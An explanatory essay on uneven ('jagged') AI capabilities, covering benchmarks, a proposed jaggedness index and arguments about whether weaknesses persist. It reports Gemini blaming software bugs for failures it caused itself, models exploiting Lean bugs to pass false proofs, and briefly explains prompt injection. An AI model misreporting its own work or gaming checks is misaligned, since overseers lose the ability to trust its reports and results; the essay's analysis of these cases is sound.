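# Will capable AI models keep a lasting weakness, and how does that differ from a person who is bad at one thing?

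## What uneven ability means and how it is measured

Large language models are computer programs that learn from very large amounts of text and, more recently, images. They answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks. A model can do work that only a few specialists could do, yet fail at something most people find easy. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness, meaning a profile of strengths and weaknesses that differs markedly from the usual human one.

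GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a clear case of uneven ability. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It also helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, where the best earlier bound was 240. Two months later, in *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave the same model pictures with short questions that ordinary adults find easy, such as how many eggs three trays can hold. GPT-6 Astra found the right answer at least once in three tries for only 27.5% of the counting questions, and none of the eight models tested did better. Three people had independently answered every counting question correctly. Su and colleagues had removed questions that models already answered well, so the figure does not measure counting ability in general,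 but it does show that the model fails repeatedly on some counting questions that people find easy.

In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and co-authors described a "jagged technological frontier" after an experiment with management consultants. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) reports that AI improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. The frontier separates what AI can do from what it cannot, and how hard a task seems to a person is a poor guide to which side it falls on. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy supplied the other common phrase, "jagged intelligence", in a 2024 post on the social network X. He collected mistakes by models that could solve complex mathematics problems but failed to identify the larger of 9.11 and 9.9. One model counted two r's in "barrier", which has three.

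### Three kinds of weakness

The prediction that AI "will still be bad at something" can mean any of three things. A lasting weakness is a task at which models stay below human level through successive generations. A shifting weakness means that every generation is below human level at some task, but the task changes from one generation to the next. A relative weakness is a task at which a model matches or beats people but performs much worse than it does at its best tasks.

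The invented scores below, out of 100, keep the claims apart. A typical person scores 70 on each task.

| Model line | Generation | Counting objects | Planning a trip | Understanding a vague request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 40 | 75 | 80 |
| A | 2 | 50 | 88 | 90 |
| A | 3 | 60 | 97 | 96 |
| B | 1 | 40 | 75 | 80 |
| B | 2 | 85 | 60 | 88 |
| B | 3 | 92 | 90 | 62 |
| C | 1 | 72 | 80 | 76 |
| C | 2 | 75 | 92 | 88 |
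| C | 3 | 78 | 99 | 96 |

Line A has a lasting weakness in counting, even though its counting improves with each generation. Each model in line B is bad at something, but never the same thing twice, so it would have been right to predict that the next model would be bad at something and wrong to predict that it would be bad at counting. Line C beats the typical person at every task from the start, including counting, its worst task. Someone who saw only the third generation could not tell lines A and B apart, because each has a single task with a score of around 60.

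Line B is also odder than it looks, because its scores have to fall. If new models never get worse at any task on a fixed list, any task still below human level at the end was below it all along, so the weakness lasted. A weakness can therefore shift only if new models lose old abilities or if people keep adding tasks to the list (and earlier models would probably have failed those tasks too, had anyone tried them). Losses do seem to happen, though the evidence here is one reviewer's judgment of a new model, not a measurement. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed GPT-6.2 Astra, the November successor to GPT-6 Astra, and judged that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted, a fault that had seemed to be in the past.

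*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight capabilities for each of several AI systems, and the results roughly resemble line C's pattern. The systems differ in overall level, but their strengths fall in much the same order, with language and memory for facts near the top and planning actions and keeping track of objects near the bottom. This order shows which abilities are relatively weak, but human scores are needed to tell whether the weakest falls short of a person's.

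How uneven a model's ability looks also depends on how finely one divides the tasks, since a field such as mathematics can look like a single strength until a specialist examines its parts. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, written days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, Gowers (2026) called the results extraordinarily impressive. He still doubted that models beat all people at all aspects of mathematics, because their speed would then have produced a flood of results. Vision also divides into parts. GPT-6 Astra solved 83.4% of the HumanSightBench questions that depend on fine visual differences, but 31.7% in the category that includes counting. An average over either field would hide the weakness, so AI could have "caught up in vision" on average and still lag at a task somebody needs done.

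### Missing abilities, unreliable ones and tools

A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because it uses the ability inconsistently. Suppose a model gets a task right nine times in ten, and its tries are independent. In four tries, it has a 99.99% chance (1 − 0.1⁴) of succeeding at least once, but only about a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of succeeding every time. A model's reliability gap is the difference between what it can do at least once and what it does every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found such a gap on elementary tasks. The five best models solved every group of questions at least once in four tries, but only 80.5% to 92.4% of the groups every time.

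The counting result looks more like a missing ability. A model with a 50% chance of answering each question correctly would fail three times in a row on only one question in eight, but GPT-6 Astra did so on nearly three quarters of them. Occasional carelessness can't explain that many repeated failures, though more tries might still produce a few right answers.

A model's measured ability also depends on the tools it is given. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, built 85 picture puzzles that a person solves by looking back and forth, for instance by following a rope through its crossings. Three people averaged 96.1%, at about half a minute per puzzle. Claude Fable 5, a leading model from Anthropic, solved 3.5% when it had only the picture and its own reasoning. When it could also write and run image-analysis code, it solved 50.6%, and each puzzle took about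 14 minutes and cost $7.63. In the remaining failures, the code often misread realistic textures, and the models accepted its output although a glance at the picture would have exposed the mistake.

Even when a model is tested alone, its score depends on the software that passes information between it and the test. The non-profit ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzle games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with software that preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. A buyer will care about the higher figure, since the buyer can use the better software. Comparing one generation with the next requires keeping the set-up fixed, because otherwise an improvement in the software will look like an improvement in the model.

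### The jaggedness index

A group at Google DeepMind has proposed a way to put a number on unevenness. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, take a model's score on each task and work out how far it lies from the human average, in units of the human standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ among themselves. If people average μ on a task with a standard deviation of σ, a model that scores x has the z-score

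z = (x − μ) / σ

A z of 0 is average human performance, and a z of −1 is one standard deviation below it. Models can do a few things that hardly anyone can, which would produce enormous z-scores, so Morris and colleagues clip every score at a limit. With a limit of 3, anything above 3 counts as 3 and anything below −3 counts as −3. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the N clipped scores around their own mean, z̄:

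J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

A model that is equally far above people on every task has J = 0, and so does a model that is equally far below them.

The worked example compares two Google models on AIME 2025, a competition paper of 15 mathematics questions, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles on coloured grids.

| Model | Test | Human average | Human standard deviation | Model's score | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
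| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z-scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-scores are −1.02 and 1.99, so its J is 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro's are 0.47 and 2.29, so its J is 0.91. The newer model is better at both tasks, and its ability is more even across them.

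This is not evidence that models in general are becoming smoother, and Morris and colleagues offer the figures only to illustrate the method. Nearly all of the change comes from the visual puzzles, where the z-score rose by 1.49, compared with 0.30 for mathematics. If they had picked a visual test on which the newer model had not improved, J would have gone up. The z-scores also have a maximum, 2.50 on AIME and 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1. A model that answered everything correctly would therefore have J = 0.47, and any model that approaches full marks on both tests will approach that figure, however badly it does on other tests.

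GPT-6 Astra's results show how much the choice of tasks can change J. OpenAI reports a score of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, which gives a z of 1.50. Assuming full marks on AIME, J is 0.50, a third of the value for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Adding the counting questions as a third task raises J to 2.39. The three people who checked those questions got all of them right, so the human standard deviation in that group is zero, z can't be calculated, and clipping sets the model's z to −3. With a limit of 2 instead of 3, the same three results give a J of 1.78. None of these numbers is a fair estimate of GPT-6 Astra's jaggedness, partly because the counting questions were selected as ones that models tend to fail. But they show a problem with the formula. People barely differ on tasks that nearly everybody gets right, which are the tasks that make jaggedness striking, so the arbitrary limit ends up determining the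 score.

The choice of human baseline matters as much. Morris and colleagues treat the AIME figures as an expert baseline, while the ARC-AGI-1 figures represent people more generally. Ordinary adults would solve few AIME questions, so with them as the baseline, both Gemini models would very probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics. J would then be 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro, and the newer model's progress in mathematics would not affect the result. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) instead uses the percentage of a human sample that a system outperforms on each of ten mental faculties. This avoids dividing by a tiny standard deviation, but it cannot show any improvement once a system has outperformed everyone in the sample.

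J does not record which task is the weak one, so a lasting weakness and a shifting one can produce the same series of values. A model that beats people at every task, but by very unequal margins, also gets a high J. For predicting future weaknesses, the task-by-task profile is more useful than J.

### Why people are the yardstick

People are also better at some tasks than others, and so is the average of a large group. The z-score removes this human pattern because it compares the model with people on one task at a time. A model that was strong where people are strong and weak where people are weak would have about the same z-score on every task, and Morris and colleagues would call it smooth. Jaggedness in their sense is a difference from the human pattern, and they acknowledge that the concept is anthropocentric.

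A practical reason to accept this is that users judge what a model can do partly from what they have just seen it do, a habit they learned from dealing with other people. Karpathy writes that people's knowledge and problem-solving skills are highly correlated and grow together from birth to adulthood. A colleague who can prove theorems can therefore be trusted to count eggs. Morris and colleagues warn that users may make the same inference about a model and, after seeing what it does best, overestimate how well it does its weakest tasks.

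Karpathy's contrast needs some qualification, though, because abilities are also correlated among models. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models and found a single "general factor" across ten benchmarks, which means roughly that models good at one benchmark tend to be good at the rest. They also report that models still struggle with tasks that are trivial for people. The two findings are compatible because a general factor describes how models differ from one another, and a simple task that every model fails does not contribute to those differences.

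### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that neither a silly mistake nor a brilliant proof shows whether a model is really intelligent. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and general intelligence as the capacity to do so across a wide range of goals and environments. There are a great many of both and no neutral way to list and weight them, so any single score for general intelligence depends on its maker's choices, and an equally reasonable set of choices would rank the same systems differently. (J swings for the same reason.) They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", meaning that AI is superhuman at some things, subhuman at others, and liable to errors that few people would make.

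On this view, a bizarre error shows only that a system has a blind spot. People have blind spots too. Optical illusions fool nearly everyone, but no one concludes that humans lack general intelligence. Likewise, a single feat doesn't show that a system has general intelligence. High IQ scores may go along with wider abilities in people, but there is no reason to assume that this correlation within one species also holds for machines.

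The main objection is that some errors show that a model never had the ability it seemed to have, rather than that the ability has a blind spot. This objection grew out of work on adversarial examples, which are pictures altered so slightly that people see no change, yet an image classifier mislabels them. Ian Goodfellow and co-authors concluded in 2015 that such classifiers had built a "Potemkin village", a façade that holds up only on ordinary inputs, instead of learning the underlying concepts. The critic Gary Marcus likewise called this kind of learning superficial.

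Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply by citing 2019 experiments in which Andrew Ilyas and co-authors found that the classifiers respond consistently to real features of the pictures that people cannot see. This means the classifiers work by an alien method and not by luck. The reply answers the charge of fakery well but the underlying worry less well, because a system that relies on invisible features succeeds only while those features accompany the thing people care about, and nobody can tell by looking when they stop. The general factor that Haznitrama and colleagues found also supports a single scale somewhat more than Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow, at least for ranking today's models.

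Their argument is about single errors and narrow ranges of tasks. GPT-5.5, the best of the six unaided models that Zhang and colleagues compared, scored zero on 11 of the 17 kinds of puzzle they used, including ones that involve counting, tracing and comparing. Spending nearly a hundred times as much on its reasoning raised its overall score only from 2.4% to 10.6%. Such broad failure is good evidence that the model lacks a visual ability people have, however one describes its intelligence.

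## The case that AI models will keep weaknesses

GPT-6 Astra's failures at counting help predict its successors' failures only if something keeps causing failures of that kind. Most people who expect AI to keep weaknesses agree that it is improving fast, but they think the way developers train models, and the nature of much of the work people want done, will keep causing weaknesses that general progress does not fix.

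Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board and the interim head of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, made this case at a conference in Berkeley in October 2025. In the published transcript, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, she suggests that AI may keep getting better while it keeps "sucking in important ways". She was responding to two common expectations. One is the "drop-in remote worker", an AI system that could do everything a person does from a home office, so employers wouldn't have to adapt anything. The other is that AI will soon automate AI research and then fix whatever it is still bad at.

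Toner's clearest example of such thinking is a chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. It puts GPT-2 level with a preschooler, GPT-3 with an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 with a smart high school student, and then extends the line to an automated AI researcher. Such a scale suits AI badly because AI abilities, unlike children's, don't grow more or less together. In a project called AI Village, Google's Gemini model was assigned to sell merchandise online. It made some sales and wrote a blog post that blamed software bugs for an unresponsive "publish" button and other problems. One bug was real, but the other problems arose because Gemini could not click accurately, and no age on Aschenbrenner's scale combines that weakness with the ability to write such a post.

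In a 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, Toner suggests that people expect the unevenness in AI models' abilities to go away because they take humans as the reference point. They assume that whatever is difficult for us is difficult in itself, when the difficulty may only reflect how we evolved.

### Four sources of unevenness

Some work is hard to check. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, something scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what scored well. This works best on verifiable tasks, whose results a person or program can check quickly and accurately, such as a proof or a program with tests. Toner contrasts these with planning a summer of camps for two or three children. Parents have to compare day, week-long and sleepaway camps, their accreditation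 and reviews, and which ones the children's friends will attend. This isn't intellectually demanding, but it is hard to score. A program can check whether two camps overlap or the total exceeds the budget, but the parents find out whether the children enjoyed themselves only after the summer. If developers reward only what they can score, the model gets better at making schedules that fit the dates and budget, but its training doesn't push it to choose camps the children will enjoy.

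Other work depends on context that nobody can write down. A model works from its context window, the text and images it can process at one time. A programmer can paste a body of code into that window, but a colleague of Toner's at CSET, who spends nearly all her time managing the centre's finances, could not fit her job into it. Georgetown has several awkward web portals for different parts of the work, and the guidance is spread across documents, some of them out of date. When something fails, she has to know who can grant an exception, whether that person prefers an email or a phone call, and how to stay on good enough terms to get help. A model given only the documents would follow the outdated ones too, and a cleverer model would still lack the corrections, which exist only in people's heads. Toner adds that a system built to handle Georgetown would probably be a one-off, so somebody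 would have to start again at the next university.

Adversaries create a different kind of gap because they search for the inputs a model handles worst. Toner compares a scientific team, in which everybody wants the AI to succeed, with military work and with any service open to the web. Agents that read web pages or emails are open to prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in the text and the model follows them as if its user had written them. As an invented example, suppose one input in 10,000 makes an agent reveal private data. A research group that feeds it 100 ordinary documents a day will hit the problem about once in 100 days. An attacker who can try 10,000 different inputs has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then use it repeatedly. Making the model ten times as robust would make the research group's problem negligible, but the attacker would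 only need ten times as many tries. Toner accepts that models are getting harder to trick, but argues that the same model can be good enough for one industry and unusable in another.

Toner's remaining source of lasting weakness is physical work, along with relationships that people build partly by being present. Many definitions of advanced AI now cover only "cognitive" tasks, often meaning whatever a person can do remotely. That already excludes a lot of work, and Toner thinks the boundary is also less clear than it looks. Her husband is a chemist who often builds a part in the machine shop, finds that it doesn't quite work, figures out why and builds another. When he worked in Germany, a senior scientist with 40 or 50 years in the laboratory advised him. The scientist could have given that advice over a video call, so it counts as cognitive work, but the knowledge behind it came from decades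 of handling equipment. Toner finds it hard to imagine a model giving such advice well without that experience. Materials research is a much easier case when machines can mix powders or liquids and measure the results automatically, so the weakness would affect some kinds of research more than others. Models already get on with one person by text, but Toner thinks it is harder to handle a video call full of people with conflicting interests, as an experienced executive does.

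Toner says her view is consistent with AI eventually surpassing people at most or all things, and with its being very disruptive in the short run. She does not call any of the four kinds of work impossible for AI, and thinks models are probably improving at many of them. She is interested in the order in which abilities arrive, how long the gaps between them are, and how heavily people can use each one when it arrives. She compares the process to hot and cold fluid mixing in a box, which ends up at a single temperature but has patches of hot and cold for a long time before that. In ChinaTalk's interview she says she isn't certain that jaggedness will persist, only that smooth, rapid progress is "not my best guess". If it does persist, she expects people to exploit AI's strengths heavily over the next five to ten years, and thinks it less likely that an automated researcher will make ten years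 of progress in six months.

These concessions make the argument easy to accept but hard to test. Toner gives no dates, so a weakness that lasts 18 months and one that lasts 20 years would both fit it.

### How training leaves gaps

A month after Toner's talk, Karpathy developed the point about checking in a post called *Verifiability*, which Willison (2025) quotes and MarketNews reposted. He lists three conditions that let a model practise a task. The environment has to be resettable, so that the model can start again; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automatic process can score each one. Repairing a program that comes with tests meets all three conditions, while choosing a company's strategy meets none, since nobody can rerun the year, one attempt takes several years, and people may never agree on whether skill or luck produced the result. Karpathy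 writes that where practice is impossible, ability has to come from imitation or from the "neural net magic of generalization". He therefore expects models to lag on creative and strategic tasks, and on those that combine knowledge of the world, context and common sense.

Cost has the same effect. Karpathy writes in his review of 2025 that training against automatic rewards improved ability so much per dollar that it used up computing power meant for pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. Most of that year's progress came from longer reinforcement learning on models of about the same size. The tasks that were easiest to score therefore got the best training method and most of the new spending.

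Verifiability can't be the whole explanation, though. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, by Dubach, reports an example from a talk Karpathy gave in 2026. Models that excel at code and mathematics give the wrong answer when asked whether to walk to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, and a program could check that instantly. Karpathy's later account adds a second factor to explain such cases, which a summary of the talk reposted by MarketNews calls "training attention". Models may get no practice at a checkable task because no developer included it in training. Karpathy (2026) also says that expected revenue influences what laboratories include. By Dubach's account, he thinks everything can be automated eventually and that verifiability mostly determines the order, so he does not regard these gaps as permanent.

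In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, the forum writer invertedpassion (2026) describes how specialist data companies, in an industry now worth about $10 billion, divide the economy into sectors and then into ever smaller tasks, such as buying a foreign company with borrowed money. The companies hire people who do this work for a living to design simulated workplaces with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success, and AI laboratories buy these environments by the thousand. Which tasks are covered therefore depends on which ones somebody thought worth simulating. Patel, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, remarks that all this would be pointless if models were about to start learning on the job.

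The same industry also weakens the argument somewhat, because an expert's marking scheme can make a fuzzy task partly checkable. Todd (2026) argues in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* that verifiability is a matter of degree and that models are just a couple of years behind on hard-to-check work.

A marking scheme is of little use, however, if the practice environment behaves differently from the real one. Roboticists call this difference the sim-to-real gap, and Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, thinks it also explains much of AI models' unevenness at office work. The company Figure taught a simulated robot to walk, packing years of practice into a few hours, and a real robot could then walk without further adjustment. When researchers tried to teach a simulated hand to hammer a nail by trial and error, it learned an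 awkward grip. One robotics executive told Lee's colleague that walking is different because "the floor doesn't do anything". A hammer shifts in the hand, and if the simulation gets the friction slightly wrong, the robot may learn a technique that fails with a real hammer.

By Lee's reasoning, code and mathematics resemble walking. A programming language has exact rules, so a skill learned in training works the same way outside it. Most professional work involves other people, whose reactions are far harder to simulate than the behavior of a hammer. Developers can still collect human demonstrations or let a mediocre system learn in real use, but both are slower and more expensive. Lee's reasoning improves on Karpathy's rule by explaining why a task with a clear score, such as whether a customer bought something, can still be hard to train for. A simulated customer may not want what a real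 one wants. The argument is a reason to expect slow progress, and Lee uses it to doubt that AI will massively disrupt other professions in 2027 or 2028.

This would matter less if skills transferred easily from tasks a model has practised to tasks it hasn't. In *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2026) argues that they transfer poorly, for a more basic reason than the choice of training tasks. A language model begins by predicting the next word in a vast quantity of text. People learn by acting on the world, and they have bodies, are curious and care about what happens to them. Mitchell concludes that any internal picture of the world a model may have is unlike ours, so a change of wording that makes no difference to a person can lead the model to make mistakes.

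One of Mitchell's examples is a math problem from researchers at Apple. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The size of the kiwis doesn't affect the total, which is 190. Adding irrelevant remarks like this made all the models in the study perform substantially worse. Mitchell also recalls a 2018 report of a network that classified skin lesions accurately, partly by detecting rulers, which often appeared in doctors' photographs of malignant lesions. She quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this very fundamental.

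Mitchell's evidence is better than her explanation, though it is getting old. The kiwi result is from 2025 at the latest, and the best current models answer every elementary question on Kelly and colleagues' exam correctly at least once, so the remaining gap there is in reliability. Her explanation contrasts active people with passive text predictors, which fits pretraining much better than reinforcement learning, where a model tries things and its training depends on what happens. Mitchell describes the later stages of training mainly as human workers rating answers. But a model that has tried millions of times to repair software has intervened in a kind of world, though a narrow one where it has nothing at stake.

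If developers set out to fix a weakness, Karpathy would expect it to go away once there is a good training environment for the task. Mitchell would expect the model to improve on the versions of the task it has practised but still fail on versions that a person would regard as the same.

### Navier–Stokes as the best case

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Many people took it as a sign that models could soon work on their own in most fields. Kruer, in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, argues that the result shows very little about other fields, because no task could have suited the training method better.

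Kruer's reasoning starts with reward hacking, in which a model earns its score without doing what people wanted. Proving a theorem leaves almost no room for it. The statement to be proved is already an exact specification that mathematicians have examined for decades. Translating it into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, is straightforward because the definitions it needs already exist there and have been used heavily. Lean's designers also worked specifically to keep false proofs from passing. Even so, bugs in Lean have let models get false proofs accepted in the past. Since this can happen in the most favourable setting, Kruer expects much worse when the goal is "make this product easier to use".

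Kruer thinks that writing exact specifications for other work, the obvious remedy, is usually too expensive. The writer has to know both the field and how to specify things rigorously, and in most fields hardly anyone knows both. He compares this with chip design, where he says there are usually about three specification and validation engineers for every design engineer, and occasionally five. At three to one, a model that did all the design for free would remove only a quarter of the engineering labour. At five to one, it would remove a sixth. Specifications also tend to change as the work reveals what people need, so people can't write them once and leave the rest to the model.

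That leaves human review, which is slower than a model's output. Reviewers can also miss flaws in work that merely looks right, whether a person or a model produced it. Kruer cites the xz backdoor, malicious code that an attacker slipped into a widely used compression tool, and the deliberately flawed changes that University of Minnesota researchers submitted to the Linux operating system. He concludes that only three kinds of firm can let a model work unsupervised: those that can tolerate failures, those with a few narrow tasks and good guardrails, and those that already pay for rigorous specification, such as chip designers and drug developers. For other firms, a model will be something like a brilliant intern who is useful under supervision.

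Kruer is convincing about why mathematics came first. He is less convincing when he claims that models generalise well only to tasks very close to those they trained on, and that even a small change to a familiar task leads to outright failure or reward hacking. He gives no measurements for this. His main evidence that models lack real autonomy is that software companies still employ and hire weak programmers who would score far below the models they supervise. Slow adoption would also explain this. He rules that out, but he relies on the same argument and offers no separate evidence.

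His cost argument also assumes that people will keep doing the specifying and validating. If models take over much of that work, the costs change, and people are left with the smaller job of confirming that the specification expresses what somebody wanted. That job is hard to hand over completely because only people can say with authority what they want. But needing people for that job is a much narrower weakness than the one he describes.

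### A model that fails the easiest puzzle

No one can trace most failures of large models to a cause, because the models are too complicated and their training data is too secret. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, avoided this problem by building a small language model and controlling all of its training. He trained it on the 15 puzzle, a four-by-four grid with 15 numbered tiles and one empty square, in which the player slides the tiles into order.

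Bhatia generated a million random starting boards and had a conventional program solve each one. He wrote each solution as a string of symbols, with 16 for the starting board, then the number of the tile moved at each step, and a full stop when the puzzle was solved. He then trained a GPT, the general design behind ChatGPT, from scratch to predict the next symbol in these strings, which amounts to predicting the next move.

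The model solved 99.9% of 3,000 new random boards. It played exactly the teaching program's moves on 2,996 of them, solved two by a different route, and failed two. Memorization can't explain this, because the model had seen only a million of the puzzle's more than ten trillion possible arrangements.

Bhatia then gave it a board one move from the solution. The model made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that could not move. When he gave it a board already in order, where the correct response was an immediate full stop, it again made a few moves and lost. It assigned its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

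The explanation is that he trained the model on random boards, which are nearly always well scrambled. Only about one board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution. With a million random boards, there is roughly a 72% chance that the model never saw such a starting board. It did see nearly solved positions at the end of each solution, but only after a long run of moves. The model's difficulty with a starting board depended on how rare such boards were in its training data, whereas a person who can solve the difficult boards can also solve the easy ones, because solving a difficult board includes solving an easy one.

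An ordinary test would not have exposed the fault. If 3,000 boards are drawn at random, the chance that even one lies within 20 moves of the solution is about one in a thousand. The 99.9% score accurately measured performance on random boards, but anyone who took it as a measure of general ability to solve the puzzle would have been wrong about the boards near the solution, which a six-year-old can solve.

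Two recent papers examine the same mechanism more abstractly. Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, treat training as a limited budget of adjustments to the model. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that concentrating this budget on a few abilities produces uneven gains unless the abilities overlap enough for one to help another. They also prove, under the same assumptions, that adding a training objective for a neglected ability can revive it. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, trained small networks on a prediction task that required only one of five sums. A simple classifier could read that sum from a network's internal state 97–98% of the time, but the other four only 5–10% of the time, which suggests that the networks had mostly learned only the arithmetic the task required.

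None of these toy systems can settle what large models will do, because their builders chose how much the tasks would have in common, and that is what people dispute about large models. Bhatia's network was trained only on puzzle solutions, whereas a commercial model has also trained on explanations of puzzles and on thousands of other tasks, and it can reason at length or write a program before it answers. Any of these might help it solve an easy board it would otherwise fail. Tsiokos says his result still has to be tested in larger systems.

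Training budgets also grow, which limits what can be concluded from Shu and Wei's theorem. Suppose an ability needs 40 units of training to reach human level, and a developer gives it 10 units out of a budget of 100. If the next model has a budget of 1,000 units and the developer gives the ability only 5% of it, the ability gets 50 units. Its share has halved, and the new model may well be more uneven than the old one, but the model has passed human level at that task.

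### Which kind of weakness each argument supports

That example describes a relative weakness, and the argument from checking doesn't by itself support anything stronger. If models improve slowly at arranging summer camps and quickly at proving theorems, the gap between the two skills can widen for years even as models surpass the typical parent at both. The weakness lasts only if progress on the hard-to-check task is so slow, or stops so early, that successive models stay below human level. Lee's sim-to-real gap is a reason to expect this in some kinds of work, but he argues for it only over the next few years.

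Weaknesses caused by gaps in training data change over time. Adding a few thousand easy boards to the training data would very probably fix the weakness in Bhatia's model, and the car-wash question would be just as easy to add. Once a failure becomes well known, some developer has a reason to fix it and some data company has a reason to sell the fix. The next model is therefore unlikely to have that failure, unless attempts to fix it have already failed. New failures keep appearing mainly because people keep asking models to do new things.

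Mitchell's argument is odd because the cause she describes would last while its effects changed. If models generalise poorly by nature, every generation will fail on some rewording or unfamiliar case, but nobody could name the case beforehand. Forecasters could be confident that a weakness will exist without knowing what to train people to do about it.

Whether models have a lasting weakness against adversaries depends on what counts as one task. Each trick works only until developers block it, so the weakness shifts from one trick to another. But resisting someone who keeps looking for new tricks could be a lasting weakness, because the opponent adapts to every fix. People also fall for fraud, so this counts as a weakness here only if models are easier to fool than the employees they would replace.

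If Kruer is right, models will remain unreliable at unsupervised work that nobody has specified exactly. This weakness would persist as they become more skilled, because a more able model is also better at satisfying the letter of a vague instruction. Models might be unable to do the work at Georgetown for just as long, though more from a lack of information than a lack of ability. A gifted new employee would do just as badly on the first morning, and it is an open question how each would be doing six months later.

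Physical work is the strongest candidate for a lasting weakness. A model without a body cannot repair a leaking fitting in a chemistry laboratory, however well it reasons, and better robots will help only as fast as people can train them to handle awkward objects. The advice of Toner's German scientist is a less certain case, because models handle words well, but too little of what he learned at the bench may have been written down.

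## The case that the weaknesses will close or stop mattering

Toner grants that models are probably getting better at many of the things they do badly. Benjamin Todd, who writes about the transition to advanced AI, thinks sceptics underrate this progress. He estimates that models are only a couple of years behind on hard-to-check tasks, so he expects those gaps to close soon. The sceptical argument he hears most often is that AI is improving only at verifiable tasks, so social judgement, taste and strategic thinking will limit its real-world use. Todd says this confuses being worse at something with improving slowly at it.

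### What a two-year lag implies

The size of the lag doesn't show how fast models are improving at the harder tasks. In the invented scores below, a skilled person scores 100. Models have just reached 100 on easy-to-check tasks, where they gain 20 points a year. On hard-to-check tasks they score 60, as they did on the easy-to-check ones two years earlier.

| Years from now | Easy to check | Hard to check, same speed | Hard to check, a quarter of the speed | Hard to check, levelling off |
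|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 120 | 80 | 65 | 76 |
| 2 | 140 | 100 | 70 | 84 |
| 4 | 180 | 140 | 80 | 90 |
| 8 | 260 | 220 | 100 | 92 |

If models improve at the same speed on both kinds of task, the lag stays at two years, and models catch up with people on the hard tasks in two years. If they improve a quarter as fast on the hard tasks, the lag grows and catching up takes eight years. In the last column, each year's gain is half the previous year's, so the score never gets past 92 and the weakness lasts. The lag measured today would be two years in every case.

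Todd therefore needs evidence about how fast models are improving, and he offers a good deal of it, including benchmark trends in law and philosophical argument and the growing sales of partly AI-written books. He allows that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. Only a large and lasting slowdown would seriously weaken his case. At 15 points a year instead of 20, models would still reach human level on the hard tasks in two years and eight months.

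If the curves are parallel, models keep a relative weakness, because the 40-point gap in the table never shrinks. If Todd is right, models will beat people at the hard-to-check tasks too, but they may be as uneven as they are now.

Todd expects similar speeds mainly because the standard training methods still work on tasks that are harder to check, though they take longer. Suppose checking an attempt at a legal brief costs ten times as much as checking an attempt at a program, and a developer triples its checking budget every year. The developer can check as many briefs as it can check programs today once its budget has grown tenfold, which takes a little over two years. If checking a brief costs a hundred times as much, the wait is a little over four years. If cost is the only obstacle, it would therefore produce the fixed lag Todd describes, as long as budgets keep growing.

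Other obstacles don't shrink as budgets grow. For instance, a larger budget would pay for more attempts at a company's strategy, but the results wouldn't come any sooner. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* argues that "hard to verify" is no more a natural category than "birds that aren't ravens". A comment on that post adds that AI will probably take over tasks that are merely expensive to check much sooner than other hard-to-verify tasks.

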